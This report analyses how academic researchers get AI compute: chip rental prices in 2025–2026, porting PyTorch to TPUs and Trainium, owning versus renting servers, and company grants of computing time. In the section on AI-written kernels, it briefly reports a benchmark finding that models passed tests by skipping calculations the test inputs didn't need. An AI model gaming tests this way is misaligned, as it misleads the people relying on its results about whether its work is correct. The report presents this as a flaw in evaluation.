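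Groups that rent GPUs also paid more. Because servers had become more expensive, some cloud companies expected a lower return on new clusters and postponed or cancelled them, though these would have added to the supply of GPUs for rent. From October 2025 to March 2026, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour to $2.35. A grant that would have rented eight H100s for a year in October would have rented fewer than six in March. Memory was only part of the cause, because demand from AI companies was also growing rapidly.

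Custom chips offered little protection against this shortage. Broadcom doesn't supply memory, but Tan said its customers could have trouble installing their accelerators because they were short of memory.

### How prices affect the compute gap

A simple formula shows when cheaper chips narrow the gap between a company and an academic group. Each one's compute is its budget divided by the price it pays:

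*compute = budget ÷ price*

The ratio between them is therefore:

*company compute ÷ academic compute = (company budget ÷ academic budget) × (academic price ÷ company price)*

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, which is 100,000 times the budget of a university group that spends $41,000. If a company with Anthropic's budget pays $2 for an hour on an H100 and the group pays $3, the company gets 150,000 times as much compute. The group gets 13,700 hours, enough to run about one and a half GPUs all year.

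| Change in price | Group pays | Company pays | Group's H100-hours | Company-to-group ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.00 | $2.00 | 13,700 | 150,000 |
| 30% less for both | $2.10 | $1.40 | 19,500 | 150,000 |
| 30% less for the company only | $3.00 | $1.40 | 13,700 | 214,000 |
| 30% less for the group, 10% less for the company | $2.10 | $1.80 | 19,500 | 117,000 |

An equal price cut gives the group 43% more compute and leaves the ratio unchanged. If only chip owners get the cut, the group has as much compute as before but falls further behind. The ratio shrinks only if the group's price falls by a larger percentage than the company's.

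Google's position is closest to the row in which only the company pays less. By the estimates above, it pays about $5,200 per H100-equivalent for TPUs, while a B200 buyer pays $12,000–16,000. If Google paid the B200 price for all its chips, the same chip budget would buy about a third to a half as much compute. Its TPUs have therefore roughly doubled or tripled its lead over a university with a fixed budget, at least in nominal speed.

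The formula holds budgets fixed, but a company may respond to lower prices by spending more. If both prices fell by 30% and the company then raised its budget by 30%, the ratio would rise from 150,000 to 195,000. Budgets have also grown much faster than prices have changed. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, so a group with a flat budget would need its price to fall by 75% a year relative to Anthropic's to keep pace.

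Changing supplier can help an individual research group more than any new chip. In July 2026, H100s rented for $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, and Google Cloud's list price was about $11.06 (IntuitionLabs, *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*, 2026). A group that moved from Google's list price to $2.74 an hour, the average for completed neocloud rentals in October, would get about four times as much compute for its money. However, cheaper providers may offer weaker networks or support, and a university's purchasing rules may exclude them.

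### The case that custom chips lower prices

The best argument for custom chips is that competition from them could lower Nvidia's prices. At a gross margin of about 75% on Nvidia's GPUs (the figure used by You et al.), a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for about $4,000. At Broadcom's 60% margin on TPUs, the same chip would sell for $2,500, or 37.5% less. If competition pushed Nvidia's margin down that far, every GPU buyer would benefit, including universities that never use a custom chip.

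Large customers already seem to benefit from the threat of switching. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia GPUs before installing a single TPU. A 30% discount would let OpenAI buy 43% more GPUs for the same money. SemiAnalysis took the saving as a sign of how competitive the TPU was, and Peddie puts the TPU's full cost at 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia server. A university couldn't make the same threat, because nobody would expect it to replace its GPUs with a gigawatt of TPUs.

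Server prices also suggest that discounts went mainly to the largest buyers. You et al. collected several estimates of H100 server prices. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis put a complete eight-GPU server at about $34,000 per GPU. Its estimate for hyperscalers in 2025 was about $23,700, or 30% less. But in a small set of public price listings, the price stayed around $35,000 per GPU. If these figures are representative, ordinary customers went from paying about the same as hyperscalers to paying almost 50% more. However, the earlier estimate wasn't specifically for hyperscalers, and the H100 was ageing by 2025, so the TPU may have had little to do with the discount.

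Custom chips might also free up older GPUs. An AI company that moves its work to TPUs can return its rented H100s or sell those it owns, and an old H100 is still excellent equipment for a university. A resale market for H100s and A100s opened in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

For most of 2026, AI companies held on to their old chips. SemiAnalysis found in March that the leading laboratories were renewing their H100 and H200 leases, sometimes at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. One reason is that the H100 still trains models at a competitive cost. Even in September, its rental price was rising because companies couldn't get enough newer GPUs, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

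### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

If custom chips were making GPUs cheaper for everyone, the effect should eventually appear in rental prices. The H100 is the best chip to follow because it has been on the market the longest.

| Date | H100 price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Cloud rental, Ornn platform |
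| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rental, Ornn platform |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price |

The table's four sources use different methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and some of the increase after March may come from the change to shorter rentals. But prices rose in every source that gives two readings. Nebius, a neocloud, also raised its short-term rates for four Nvidia models by 17–21% on 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). The table's last figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

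Shipments of custom chips were growing quickly during the same period. Broadcom's had more than tripled in the year to its third fiscal quarter. The increase wasn't enough to bring rents down, but it may have kept them from rising further, because Google and Anthropic would have needed far more GPUs without custom chips. However, TSMC could have used some of the packaging capacity that went to custom chips to make those GPUs. The price data alone isn't enough to determine how much difference the TPUs made.

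Rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips began to fall in November 2026. Within weeks, some had dropped by 30–40% on multi-year contracts, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in The Information. The head of Featherless AI, a small AI company, said it had rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average price. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

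Cailian Press (财联社) attributes the fall mainly to events unrelated to custom chips. A new American export order left more GPUs in the United States, at least for a while. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres also reduced demand from AI companies. Anthropic returned some of its rented chips, according to Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). If Anthropic returned them because its TPUs had arrived, this would be an example of custom chips freeing GPUs for other users, but the timing alone doesn't show that this was the reason.

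Nvidia's prices may also fall, since a cloud company that earns less from each GPU will pay less for the next one. 财联社 treats this as a risk if rents stay low, and cites a forecast by the bank Mizuho that a 4–13% price cut could lower Nvidia's gross margin by 4–12 percentage points. At a 75% margin, a 13% cut alone would lower the margin by only about four points, so the 12-point figure presumably includes other pressures, such as rising costs. Even after a 12-point drop, Nvidia's margin would remain above 60%, and its customers would save far less than the 37.5% in the earlier example.

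One price cut favoured small customers. SpaceX reduced the rent for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. The cut saves $24,000–40,000 for a group that needs eight Blackwells for 1,000 hours. But each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the new price is still $4.00–4.80 per H100-equivalent hour, well above the $2.95 for an H100. A group whose experiment fits on H100s would pay less by renting those, although their price had risen by 2% that week.

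## Moving research software to chips other than Nvidia's

Cheap time on a TPU or a Trainium chip helps a research group only if its programs run on that chip. Most AI researchers write those programs in PyTorch, a free Python toolkit that Facebook (now Meta) began developing in 2016. By one estimate, 85% of AI applications now use it. Nvidia GPUs were already the standard research hardware, so PyTorch's developers built many features for them, according to *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026). In October 2026, Google and Amazon both released new software for running PyTorch on their own chips. This software removes much, but not all, of the work of moving a program.

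### How a line of PyTorch reaches the chip

When a program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch checks which device holds them and chooses a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on that type of chip. For an Nvidia GPU, the kernel usually comes from a library that Nvidia's engineers have tuned by hand. The driver, which controls the hardware, starts the kernel, and the GPU divides the work among thousands of threads. This operation-by-operation method, called eager mode, suits research because a researcher can stop the program anywhere and look at the numbers it has computed.

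When compiling, PyTorch records a long series of operations, and a compiler translates them together. This is faster because the compiler can merge operations, such as a multiplication and the addition that follows it, so the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back.

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It includes an extended version of C++, a compiler and tuned libraries, and it works only on Nvidia's chips. Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves, but their PyTorch programs use it for every operation on an Nvidia GPU. Many projects also install packages with their own CUDA kernels, which other companies' chips can't run. These kernels often provide a faster form of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another.

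TPUs need a different kind of program from GPUs. According to PyTorch's *Helion on TPU*, a GPU has many small processing units and manages its fast memory automatically, while a TPU has a few large units and needs explicit instructions for copying data into fast memory. Google's compiler, XLA, generates those instructions. It accepts programs written in a language of about 110 basic operations, whereas PyTorch has about 300 core operations (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026, *TorchTPU*). Engineers therefore have to translate each PyTorch operation into XLA's operations before a TPU can run it.

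JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, avoids this translation because its developers built it around XLA. The same JAX program can run on a TPU or a GPU.

### Failures and slowdowns in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well research software moved between chips. They took 63 to 65 functions from each of PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, an older Google toolkit, choosing some of the most used functions and others at random from every level of popularity. They ran the toolkits' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

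| Toolkit | Functions failing some or all tests on the GPU | Functions failing some or all tests on the TPU | Working functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed at least one test on the TPU. Missing kernels were the most common reason for failure, and unsupported number types caused over 30% of PyTorch's failures.

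Of the PyTorch functions that did work, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting a small array took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16, about 6,000 times as long. A convolution, which consists mostly of multiplications and additions, took only about one and a half times as long. A long training run would probably slow down less than the extreme ratios suggest, because the tests were short and could spend most of their time compiling or moving data. The failures are harder to discount. But Mince and colleagues tested PyTorch 1.12 with software that Google has since replaced.

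### PyTorch on TPUs and Trainium in 2026

That older software, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. Researchers had to mark which parts of their program to compile, compilation was very slow, and the software had no true eager mode. Google started again in mid-2025, working with Meta's PyTorch team, and released the result, TorchTPU, as open-source software on 20 October 2026 (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*).

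The developers tested an earlier version on 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Van Greunen and colleagues report that 2,968 of them ran, while 289 needed operations that TorchTPU lacked and 19 exposed bugs. The other 1,039 had problems with the test scripts, the test system or the models themselves. Of the 3,276 models without such problems, 91% ran. The 289 failures came from only 14 missing operations, so they were quick to fix. By October TorchTPU supported about 450 operations, and the developers had confirmed that the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models ran without changes.

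This is a large improvement, but the developers chose popular models for their own test. Mince and colleagues had also sampled rarely used functions, because new research tends to need them. A group with an unusual model can't assume that TorchTPU's success rate applies to its code.

Amazon released its equivalent, TorchNeuron, as a public beta one day earlier (AWS, 2026). It runs PyTorch on Trainium in eager or compiled mode. Programmers who need faster operations can write them in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a Python-based language that gives direct control of the chip and left its test phase in April 2026. Google's counterpart for TPUs is Pallas. Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch that separates general features from Nvidia's hardware, according to Сизов.

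### Porting one experiment

A group might have trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, using its own variant of attention, and now want to use TPUs. It would first replace "cuda" with "tpu" (or "neuron" for Trainium) wherever the program names the device. It would also have to remove any package that contains CUDA kernels. If the model is standard, these changes may be enough to get it running.

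The group's attention variant may still use an operation that the new chip doesn't support. The program then stops, and someone has to rewrite that part using supported operations or write a kernel. This can be especially difficult for scientific work. Physicists and signal-processing researchers constantly use complex numbers, for example, but on Trainium only 30 operations supported them as of August 2026.

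XLA compiles a program for particular array sizes, so a batch of longer texts can trigger a new compilation. The usual remedy is to pad every text to the same length. If the texts average 600 tokens and are padded to 1,024, 41% of the token positions are padding. Operations whose output size depends on the data, such as selecting every token predicted with low confidence, are harder to adapt. The group has to rewrite them to produce a fixed-size result and ignore the unused entries.

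Compilation slows down the first step but saves time over a long run. In van Greunen and colleagues' tests on one TPU, a training step for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.0 seconds in ordinary eager mode and 0.85 seconds when compiled. At those speeds, 10,000 steps would take about five and a half hours in eager mode and a little under two and a half hours when compiled. For a much smaller Gemma model, compiling made each step almost 14 times as fast. TorchTPU also has an intermediate mode, which merges operations automatically without setup and cut the Llama step to 1.4 seconds. A researcher who changes the model often may prefer this mode to waiting for the compiler.

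The group should also check that the new chip gives the same results. TPUs do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but only two or three significant digits. Even a software update can change results. Before October 2026, converting 200 to an 8-bit integer on Trainium gave 127, the largest possible value. The number now wraps around to −56, as in ordinary PyTorch. The same release changed the default 8-bit format in one of Amazon's training kernels, which alters results without an error message. A group comparing two versions of a model therefore has to run both on the same chip with the same software.

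Google and Amazon have both made debugging easier. Google's TorchTPU has a slow mode that finishes each operation before starting the next, so an error appears at the line that caused it. Amazon's simulator runs NKI kernels on an ordinary processor, which lets a student find mistakes without renting a Trainium chip (AWS, 2026).

Finally, the group may want to split the model across many chips. PyTorch/XLA required every process to run exactly the same program, but researchers often have the first process do extra work, such as recording results. They had to remove such differences by hand. According to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the new software allows these differences and isolates the steps in which chips exchange data, because otherwise one chip can wait forever for an exchange that another never starts.

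Early results at scale are good. In a short test with a 1-billion-parameter model, throughput rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of TPUs, from 0.68 batches per second on 8 TPUs to 21.54 on 256. Google has since tested the training software on up to 8,000 TPUs and reports up to 52% utilisation for an 8-billion-parameter model (智东西, 2026, *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家*). This exceeds the 40% assumed earlier for large runs, but it is the best result from engineers who know the chip well.

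Reaching such speeds may require changing the model. Attention splits its work among parallel "heads", and Basile and colleagues note that many models use 64 numbers per token in each head, while current TPUs work best with 128 or 256. Pythia-1B uses 256, but the smaller Pythia-410M uses 64. Researchers can choose a size that suits TPUs when they train a new model, but not when they study an existing open-weight model, because the change would give them a different model from the one they meant to study.

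### Whether a port saves money

Suppose the port takes a researcher one month and costs the university $8,000, and computation on the new chip costs 25% less. The group would break even after running work that would have cost $32,000 on GPUs. Most respondents to the 2024 academic survey had no cloud budget. A company that spent $4.1 billion a year on research compute, as Anthropic did, would save about $1 billion at the same rate, enough to pay 2,000 engineers $500,000 each. If a company gives the group free computing time, the group's only cost is the labour. But if the group pays for computing time, a drop in utilisation from 40% to 30% would cancel the 25% saving.

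The work also continues after the first successful run. Amazon published five main releases of its Trainium software between April and October 2026. In August it announced that it would drop one way of writing loops in NKI, and in October it told users to move to the replacement. It is also ending support for older PyTorch software on its current chips. A group can keep using an old release, but then it misses new features and eventually loses support. Academic labs that depend on one overworked engineer may find keeping up with these changes harder than the original port. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron should reduce this work over time, because a fix in shared software helps every group that uses it.

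### The hardware lottery

Differences in software support can affect which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that some ideas win because they suit the available chips and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. It uses examples from the history of computing to show how unsuitable hardware can make a good idea look like a failure.

The argument depends on a feedback loop. Researchers judge an idea by running it, and an idea that suits existing chips runs faster, so they can test it on bigger models. Its success gives engineers a reason to tune kernels and design new chips for it, and the alternatives become more expensive by comparison. Neural networks benefited this way when researchers started training them on GPUs built for graphics. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Today's chips favour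 the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, and this may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which generates text by gradually refining a whole passage.

On TPUs, code compiled by XLA can run much more slowly than a kernel written by hand. Helion is a PyTorch language for writing kernels that run on both GPUs and TPUs. In recent measurements reported by PyTorch, a Helion attention kernel took 19.7 milliseconds on a TPU, while the version compiled by XLA took 88.3, about four and a half times as long. For plain matrix multiplication, XLA was slightly faster than Helion. The compiler does well on the most common operations but can fail to apply a rearrangement of the computation that a specialist would use.

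Suppose a student invents a replacement for attention that needs 30% less arithmetic. If standard attention runs on a kernel written by a specialist, and the student's code runs at a quarter of that kernel's efficiency, the new method takes 2.8 times as long. A reviewer who sees only running times would reject an idea that might have been faster with equal software support. The student can reduce this risk by also reporting the number of operations, but slow code still limits how large a model the student can test.

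Having more types of chip may not help researchers with unusual ideas, because TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs all do their fastest work on large, regular matrix multiplications. A method that is slow on one because it does little of that work may be slow on all of them. Support for unusual models also tends to arrive last. Google first tuned TorchTPU's text-generation software for a single popular model, Qwen3.5, and planned to add other well-known models next, according to SemiAnalysis.

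Hooker's argument faces two good objections. First, running efficiently on real hardware is itself a merit, and historical examples can't show how often the rejected ideas would have been better. Second, researchers can influence hardware too. The systolic array in the TPU, for example, came from a university. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop methods for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which could also help create a market for them. But an academic who wants a chip for an unusual method now has to persuade a designer whose main customers place orders measured in gigawatts.

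### Chips that only run finished models

A chip designed for inference may not help someone who needs to train models, even if PyTorch supports the chip. Training needs extra kernels for the backward pass and far more memory. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes 7 gigabytes. Training it at the standard 16 bytes per parameter takes 112 gigabytes, plus memory for the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. A chip with low-precision arithmetic and slow links to other chips can be excellent for inference but unsuitable for training.

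Software can also limit a chip that can train models to running finished ones. In August 2026, AWS released instructions that help an AI coding assistant port Hugging Face models to Trainium, but they only cover porting to a program that serves finished models to users.

Some academics only need to run existing models. A group that measures how open-weight models answer thousands of questions, for example, could save money by using an inference chip. Researchers who study a model's internal workings also need software that exposes its intermediate values. Those who fine-tune models, as many respondents to the 2024 survey did, usually need the backward pass.

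### JAX as a way around CUDA

Researchers who write in JAX from the start avoid much of this work. In the 2023 tests, 97% of JAX functions passed on the TPU and 98% on the GPU, so a group using JAX could choose whichever hardware is cheaper. Some academic groups already use JAX, including Stanford's Marin project, which trains open language models on TPUs.

Research groups that use JAX are a minority. TPUs appeared in only about 1% of the language-processing papers that Chen and colleagues studied, although this doesn't count people who use JAX on GPUs. JAX groups are also slower to repeat or extend other researchers' experiments, because they have to translate the PyTorch code that most of those researchers publish.

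### Kernels written by AI

AI coding models may soon do much of the porting. When OpenAI's model wrote software for Jalapeño, the chip's designers were available to help. The more relevant test for academics is how well a model writes kernels for a chip using only public information.

In *JAXBench*, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write TPU kernels for 50 operations. They compared the kernels with XLA's compiled versions of the same operations and allowed each method up to 144 attempts per operation. If no kernel was both correct and faster, they counted the operation as a 1.00× speedup, since a user could keep XLA's version.

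| Method | Operations with a correct kernel | Average speed relative to XLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 13 of 50 | 1.01× |
| Attempts with error messages and timings | 32 of 50 | 1.18× |
| The same, plus TPU documentation | 48 of 50 | 1.28× |
| Autocomp, a program that searches among the best attempts | 45 of 50 | 1.36× |

Giving the model documentation raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%. Pallas code is far rarer than CUDA code in models' training data, and without documentation the model kept using commands that don't exist. The error messages rarely mentioned the rules it was breaking, so it could not easily learn them from repeated attempts alone.

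Experts had also written kernels by hand for eight of the operations. On these, Autocomp averaged 1.60 times XLA's speed, while the experts averaged 2.08 times. Autocomp beat the experts on two operations but produced no correct kernel for two specialised forms of attention.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, did much better. With documentation, it averaged 3.82 times XLA's speed on five operations, compared with 1.59 times for Flash. Some of its biggest gains were on components of RetNet and Mamba-2, two alternatives to standard attention, where the best AI-written kernels were 9.6 and 5.7 times as fast as XLA, respectively. Mamba-2 had no expert-written TPU kernel. For an academic with an unusual model, these results are direct evidence that AI can reduce the handicap Hooker described, though five operations is a small sample.

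The study used a single TPU, so it didn't test communication between chips. Most of its researchers worked at Google, which benefits if people find TPUs easy to program. But newer models have come out since, so the results with Flash probably understate what a group could achieve now.

Tests on GPUs can overstate the speed of AI-written kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes passed a standard test by skipping calculations that the test's inputs didn't require. The usual comparison with PyTorch also left out a fast arithmetic mode that most GPU users would turn on. With both problems fixed, the best model's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. However, the models had only one try at each kernel, and the JAXBench results show that feedback helps a lot.

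Speed on one chip also doesn't reliably predict speed on another. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 47% of the correct AI-written kernels were slower than PyTorch's eager mode. The share was 18% on Nvidia's A100 and 76% on its L20, so an AI-written kernel tuned for one GPU may need retuning for another, even when Nvidia makes both.

Academics are already using these tools on custom chips. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, used an AI agent to tune a Trainium kernel for *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026). The group had extra constraints from human experts and technical advice from Amazon. A group without such advice can still check an AI-written kernel by comparing its output with that of a slow, simple version on many varied inputs. This takes some care but much less specialist knowledge than writing the kernel.

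## Cloud rental and company grants of computing time

Academics usually have to rent TPUs and Trainium chips from the companies that designed them or receive free time on them through a grant. They can get access to Nvidia GPUs in the same ways, but universities can also buy those. Renting suits a group that needs many chips for a short time, while a group that computes all year usually pays less by owning a server. A grant can provide more compute than renting or buying, but the donor decides who gets it and for how long.

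### How cloud rental works

To rent chips, a researcher opens an account with a cloud company and starts an instance, a machine with a fixed number of chips. Each account has a quota, the largest number of chips of one type that it can run at once. New accounts often have a quota of zero for the GPUs in highest demand, so the researcher has to request an increase and wait for approval. Even after approval, the researcher has to try again later if other customers are using all the chips.

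The price depends on how long the customer commits to paying and whether they can tolerate interruptions. Holori's price tracker, *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, gives these April 2026 figures for a machine with eight Nvidia B200s at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The on-demand price is calculated from the discounts.

| Way of paying | Price per hour for eight B200s | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | About $114 | The customer can stop at any time |
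| One-year commitment | $89.72 | The customer pays for every hour, used or not |
| Three-year commitment to one type of machine | $49.22 | The same, for three years |
| Spot | $26.57 | AWS can take the machine back when it needs it |

Spot machines are good value for work that can stop and restart. If a program saves its progress once an hour, an interruption wastes half an hour of computing on average. Interruptions waste more when a training run is spread over several machines, because losing one machine stops the rest.

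At the three-year rate, renting a machine with eight B200s costs about $1.3 million in total. Exxact, a server seller, was offering one for about $335,000 in September 2025. A university that can house such a machine and keep it in use for three years has little reason to rent.

AWS also sells reservations for short projects. A customer can book a block of one day to several weeks, up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS places the machines close together so they can exchange data quickly, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*. The customer pays the full reservation fee at booking. AWS adjusts its rates to supply and demand, and eight H200s cost 38% more by August 2026 than at the start of the year. A grant budgeted at the old rate would have bought over a quarter fewer hours than planned.

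The smallest unit a lab can rent matters as much as the hourly rate. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a single H100 at $5.19 an hour, or about $125 a day. Nvidia's GB200 systems start at 36 linked GPUs, so renting one for a day costs at least $9,100.

On the same list, Amazon's own Trainium2 chip costs $2.24 an hour. It has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so the equivalent of one H100 costs $3.41 an hour, a third less than AWS charges for an H100. But *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports that Massed Compute, a smaller provider, was renting H100s for $2.73 an hour in October. The group wouldn't have to port its software to use those.

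Storage and downloads cost extra. If a cloud company charges 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for data that leaves its network, 50 saved copies of the full training state of a 7-billion-parameter model, at about 112 gigabytes each, would cost $112 a month to keep and about $500 to download. These fees are a small part of the bill for a large training run. They matter more to a group with hundreds of terabytes of images or recordings, which would pay $9,000 for every 100 terabytes it moved to a cheaper provider.

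### When owning a server costs less

The University of Arizona lets its researchers buy GPUs for the university's shared cluster at close to cost. On 1 March 2026 the price was $30,293 per H200, or $242,344 for a server with eight (University of Arizona, *Buy-in*). Prices have since risen. *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report in which one person familiar with the market put the increase for GPU servers at 20–30% or more. It is therefore reasonable to assume a price of $300,000 for an eight-H200 server in late 2026, though a university without Arizona's discount might pay more. IntuitionLabs gives a range of $315,000–400,000.

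The calculation spreads the price over five years, the warranty period for researchers' machines in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Blanca Condo Cluster*. It also needs some assumptions about running costs:

- Hardware costs $60,000 a year.
- A tenth of an engineer's time costs $15,000 a year.
- Space, networking and the power the server draws when idle cost $5,000 a year.
- Electricity and cooling cost $1.44 for each hour of use, at 12 kilowatts and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

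The fixed costs come to $80,000 a year, and owning becomes cheaper above this many hours of use:

*break-even hours per year = fixed yearly cost ÷ (hourly rent − hourly electricity cost)*

Massed Compute's October price for the same type of H200 was $3.62 per GPU-hour, or $28.96 for eight. At that price, the break-even point is 80,000 ÷ 27.52, or about 2,900 hours, a third of the year. Higher rental prices lower the break-even point. AWS charged $5.97 in August for a version of the H200 with faster links between GPUs, and EconoTimes reported an implied market price of $6.88 for 28 November.

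| Assumptions about the owned server | Renting at $3.62 | Renting at $5.97 | Renting at $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,907 hours (33% of the year) | 1,727 (20%) | 1,493 (17%) |
| Three-year lifetime | 4,360 (50%) | 2,591 (30%) | 2,239 (26%) |
| Five-year lifetime, half an engineer's time | 5,087 (58%) | 3,022 (35%) | 2,612 (30%) |

Staff time can change the result more than the price of the server. A single group that maintains its own machine may need to use it for more than half the year before it saves any money. In a shared cluster, one engineer can look after many servers, which lowers the break-even point. At Arizona and Colorado, the university also pays for the staff and the machine room, so the break-even point for a group is lower still.

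Under the first set of assumptions, an H200 costs $11.60 per hour of use if it is in use for 10% of the year, $4.75 at 25%, $2.46 at 50%, and $1.61 at 80%. The $1.61 rate is less than half the lowest rent in the table.

Groups often need many GPUs at once, so total hours aren't the only consideration. Suppose a group runs one large experiment a year on 64 GPUs for a week. Renting H200s at $3.62 per GPU-hour would cost about $39,000. Running the experiment on the group's own eight-GPU server would take eight weeks, which might make the group miss a conference deadline, and the server would be idle for the other 44 weeks of the year.

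The calculation also assumes that rents stay level for five years. If they fell by 20% a year, the average rent would be about two-thirds of today's, and the break-even point against Massed Compute would rise from 33% to 51% of the year. University accounting, however, can favor buying. Many American universities add overhead to services that a grant pays for but not to large equipment. With 55% overhead, renting the $28.96 machine costs a grant nearly $45 an hour, and the break-even point falls to 21% of the year.

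Buying servers during a shortage is also risky. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that server makers were demanding up to 45% more after customers had signed contracts. A professor with a fixed grant may then have to cancel the order or accept fewer GPUs.

### What Google, Amazon and Nvidia give away

Few academics have a cloud budget, so many can rent chips only if someone else pays. Cloud companies give small credits fairly freely. Google, for example, offers researchers up to $5,000, according to the University of British Columbia's *Google Cloud Platform*. At Google's July list price, that would rent eight H100s for a little over two days. The three programmes below offer far more. Their terms come from Google's *FAQ*, Amazon Science's *Build on Trainium* and NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals*.

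| | TPU Research Cloud | Build on Trainium | Nvidia Academic Grant Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone | Mainly university researchers | Full-time faculty at institutions that train PhD students |
| Award | Free TPU quota | AWS credits, in bands of up to $50,000 or up to $250,000 "and beyond" | Up to 30,000 H100-hours |
| Duration | Temporary, with no standard length | One-time gift | Six months |
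| Main conditions | Share the results publicly and give Google feedback | Intend to use Trainium and report results to Amazon | Use Nvidia's models or software and report results to Nvidia |
| Status in 2026 | Open to applications in mid-2026 | Call in spring, decisions in August | Quarterly calls |

Google's programme is the easiest to enter. It began as the TensorFlow Research Cloud, and Google's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds" to apply. Successful applicants can start within minutes of accepting an invitation, but they still pay for storage and for the ordinary processors that control the TPUs. Google separately offers gifts of $25,000–100,000 with TPU time, some for bringing TPUs into university courses.

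Amazon announced Build on Trainium in 2024 as a $110 million programme. At launch, it offered individual grants of up to $500,000, according to Data Phoenix. Each call for proposals has a theme. The autumn 2025 call was about responsible AI and led to 34 awards at 30 universities in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore, according to Amazon Science's *34 Amazon Research Awards Build on Trainium recipients announced*. The spring 2026 call was about kernels. CIO Dive wrote at launch that participants would make all their advances open-source, but the 2026 call favours applicants who plan to release their work while letting them state that they won't.

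How long the credits last depends on how many chips a job uses. At AWS's rate of $0.596 an hour for a first-generation Trainium chip, $50,000 rents a 16-chip machine for about seven months. One of the funded projects, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, studies how to split models of up to a trillion parameters over as many as 1,024 chips. An award of $250,000 would pay for 17 days on 1,024 chips.

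Nvidia's grant is worth between $82,000 and $156,000 at the H100 prices of Massed Compute and AWS. It provides nearly three times as much computation as four A100s could do in a year, which would greatly increase the computing resources of a typical academic group. But a recipient can use only eight GPUs at once and loses any unused hours after six months, so all eight have to run about 86% of the time to use the full award. A group that spends the first two months preparing data will lose part of it. Vanderbilt University listed a deadline of 1 October 2026 for the programme. Other Nvidia tracks offer hardware that researchers can keep using after the six months. The simulation track, for example, offers up to eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, according to CTTC's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*.

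### Models and papers from donated chips

The best-known result of these programmes is GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters, released in June 2021 by EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective outside the universities. Training it on about 400 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take four A100s 11 months at 40% utilisation. EleutherAI finished in about five weeks with 256 TPU cores from the TPU Research Cloud. At the list price of nearly $8 an hour for eight such cores, given in Manning's *Appendix C. Using Google Cloud TPUs*, the computing time was worth around $215,000.

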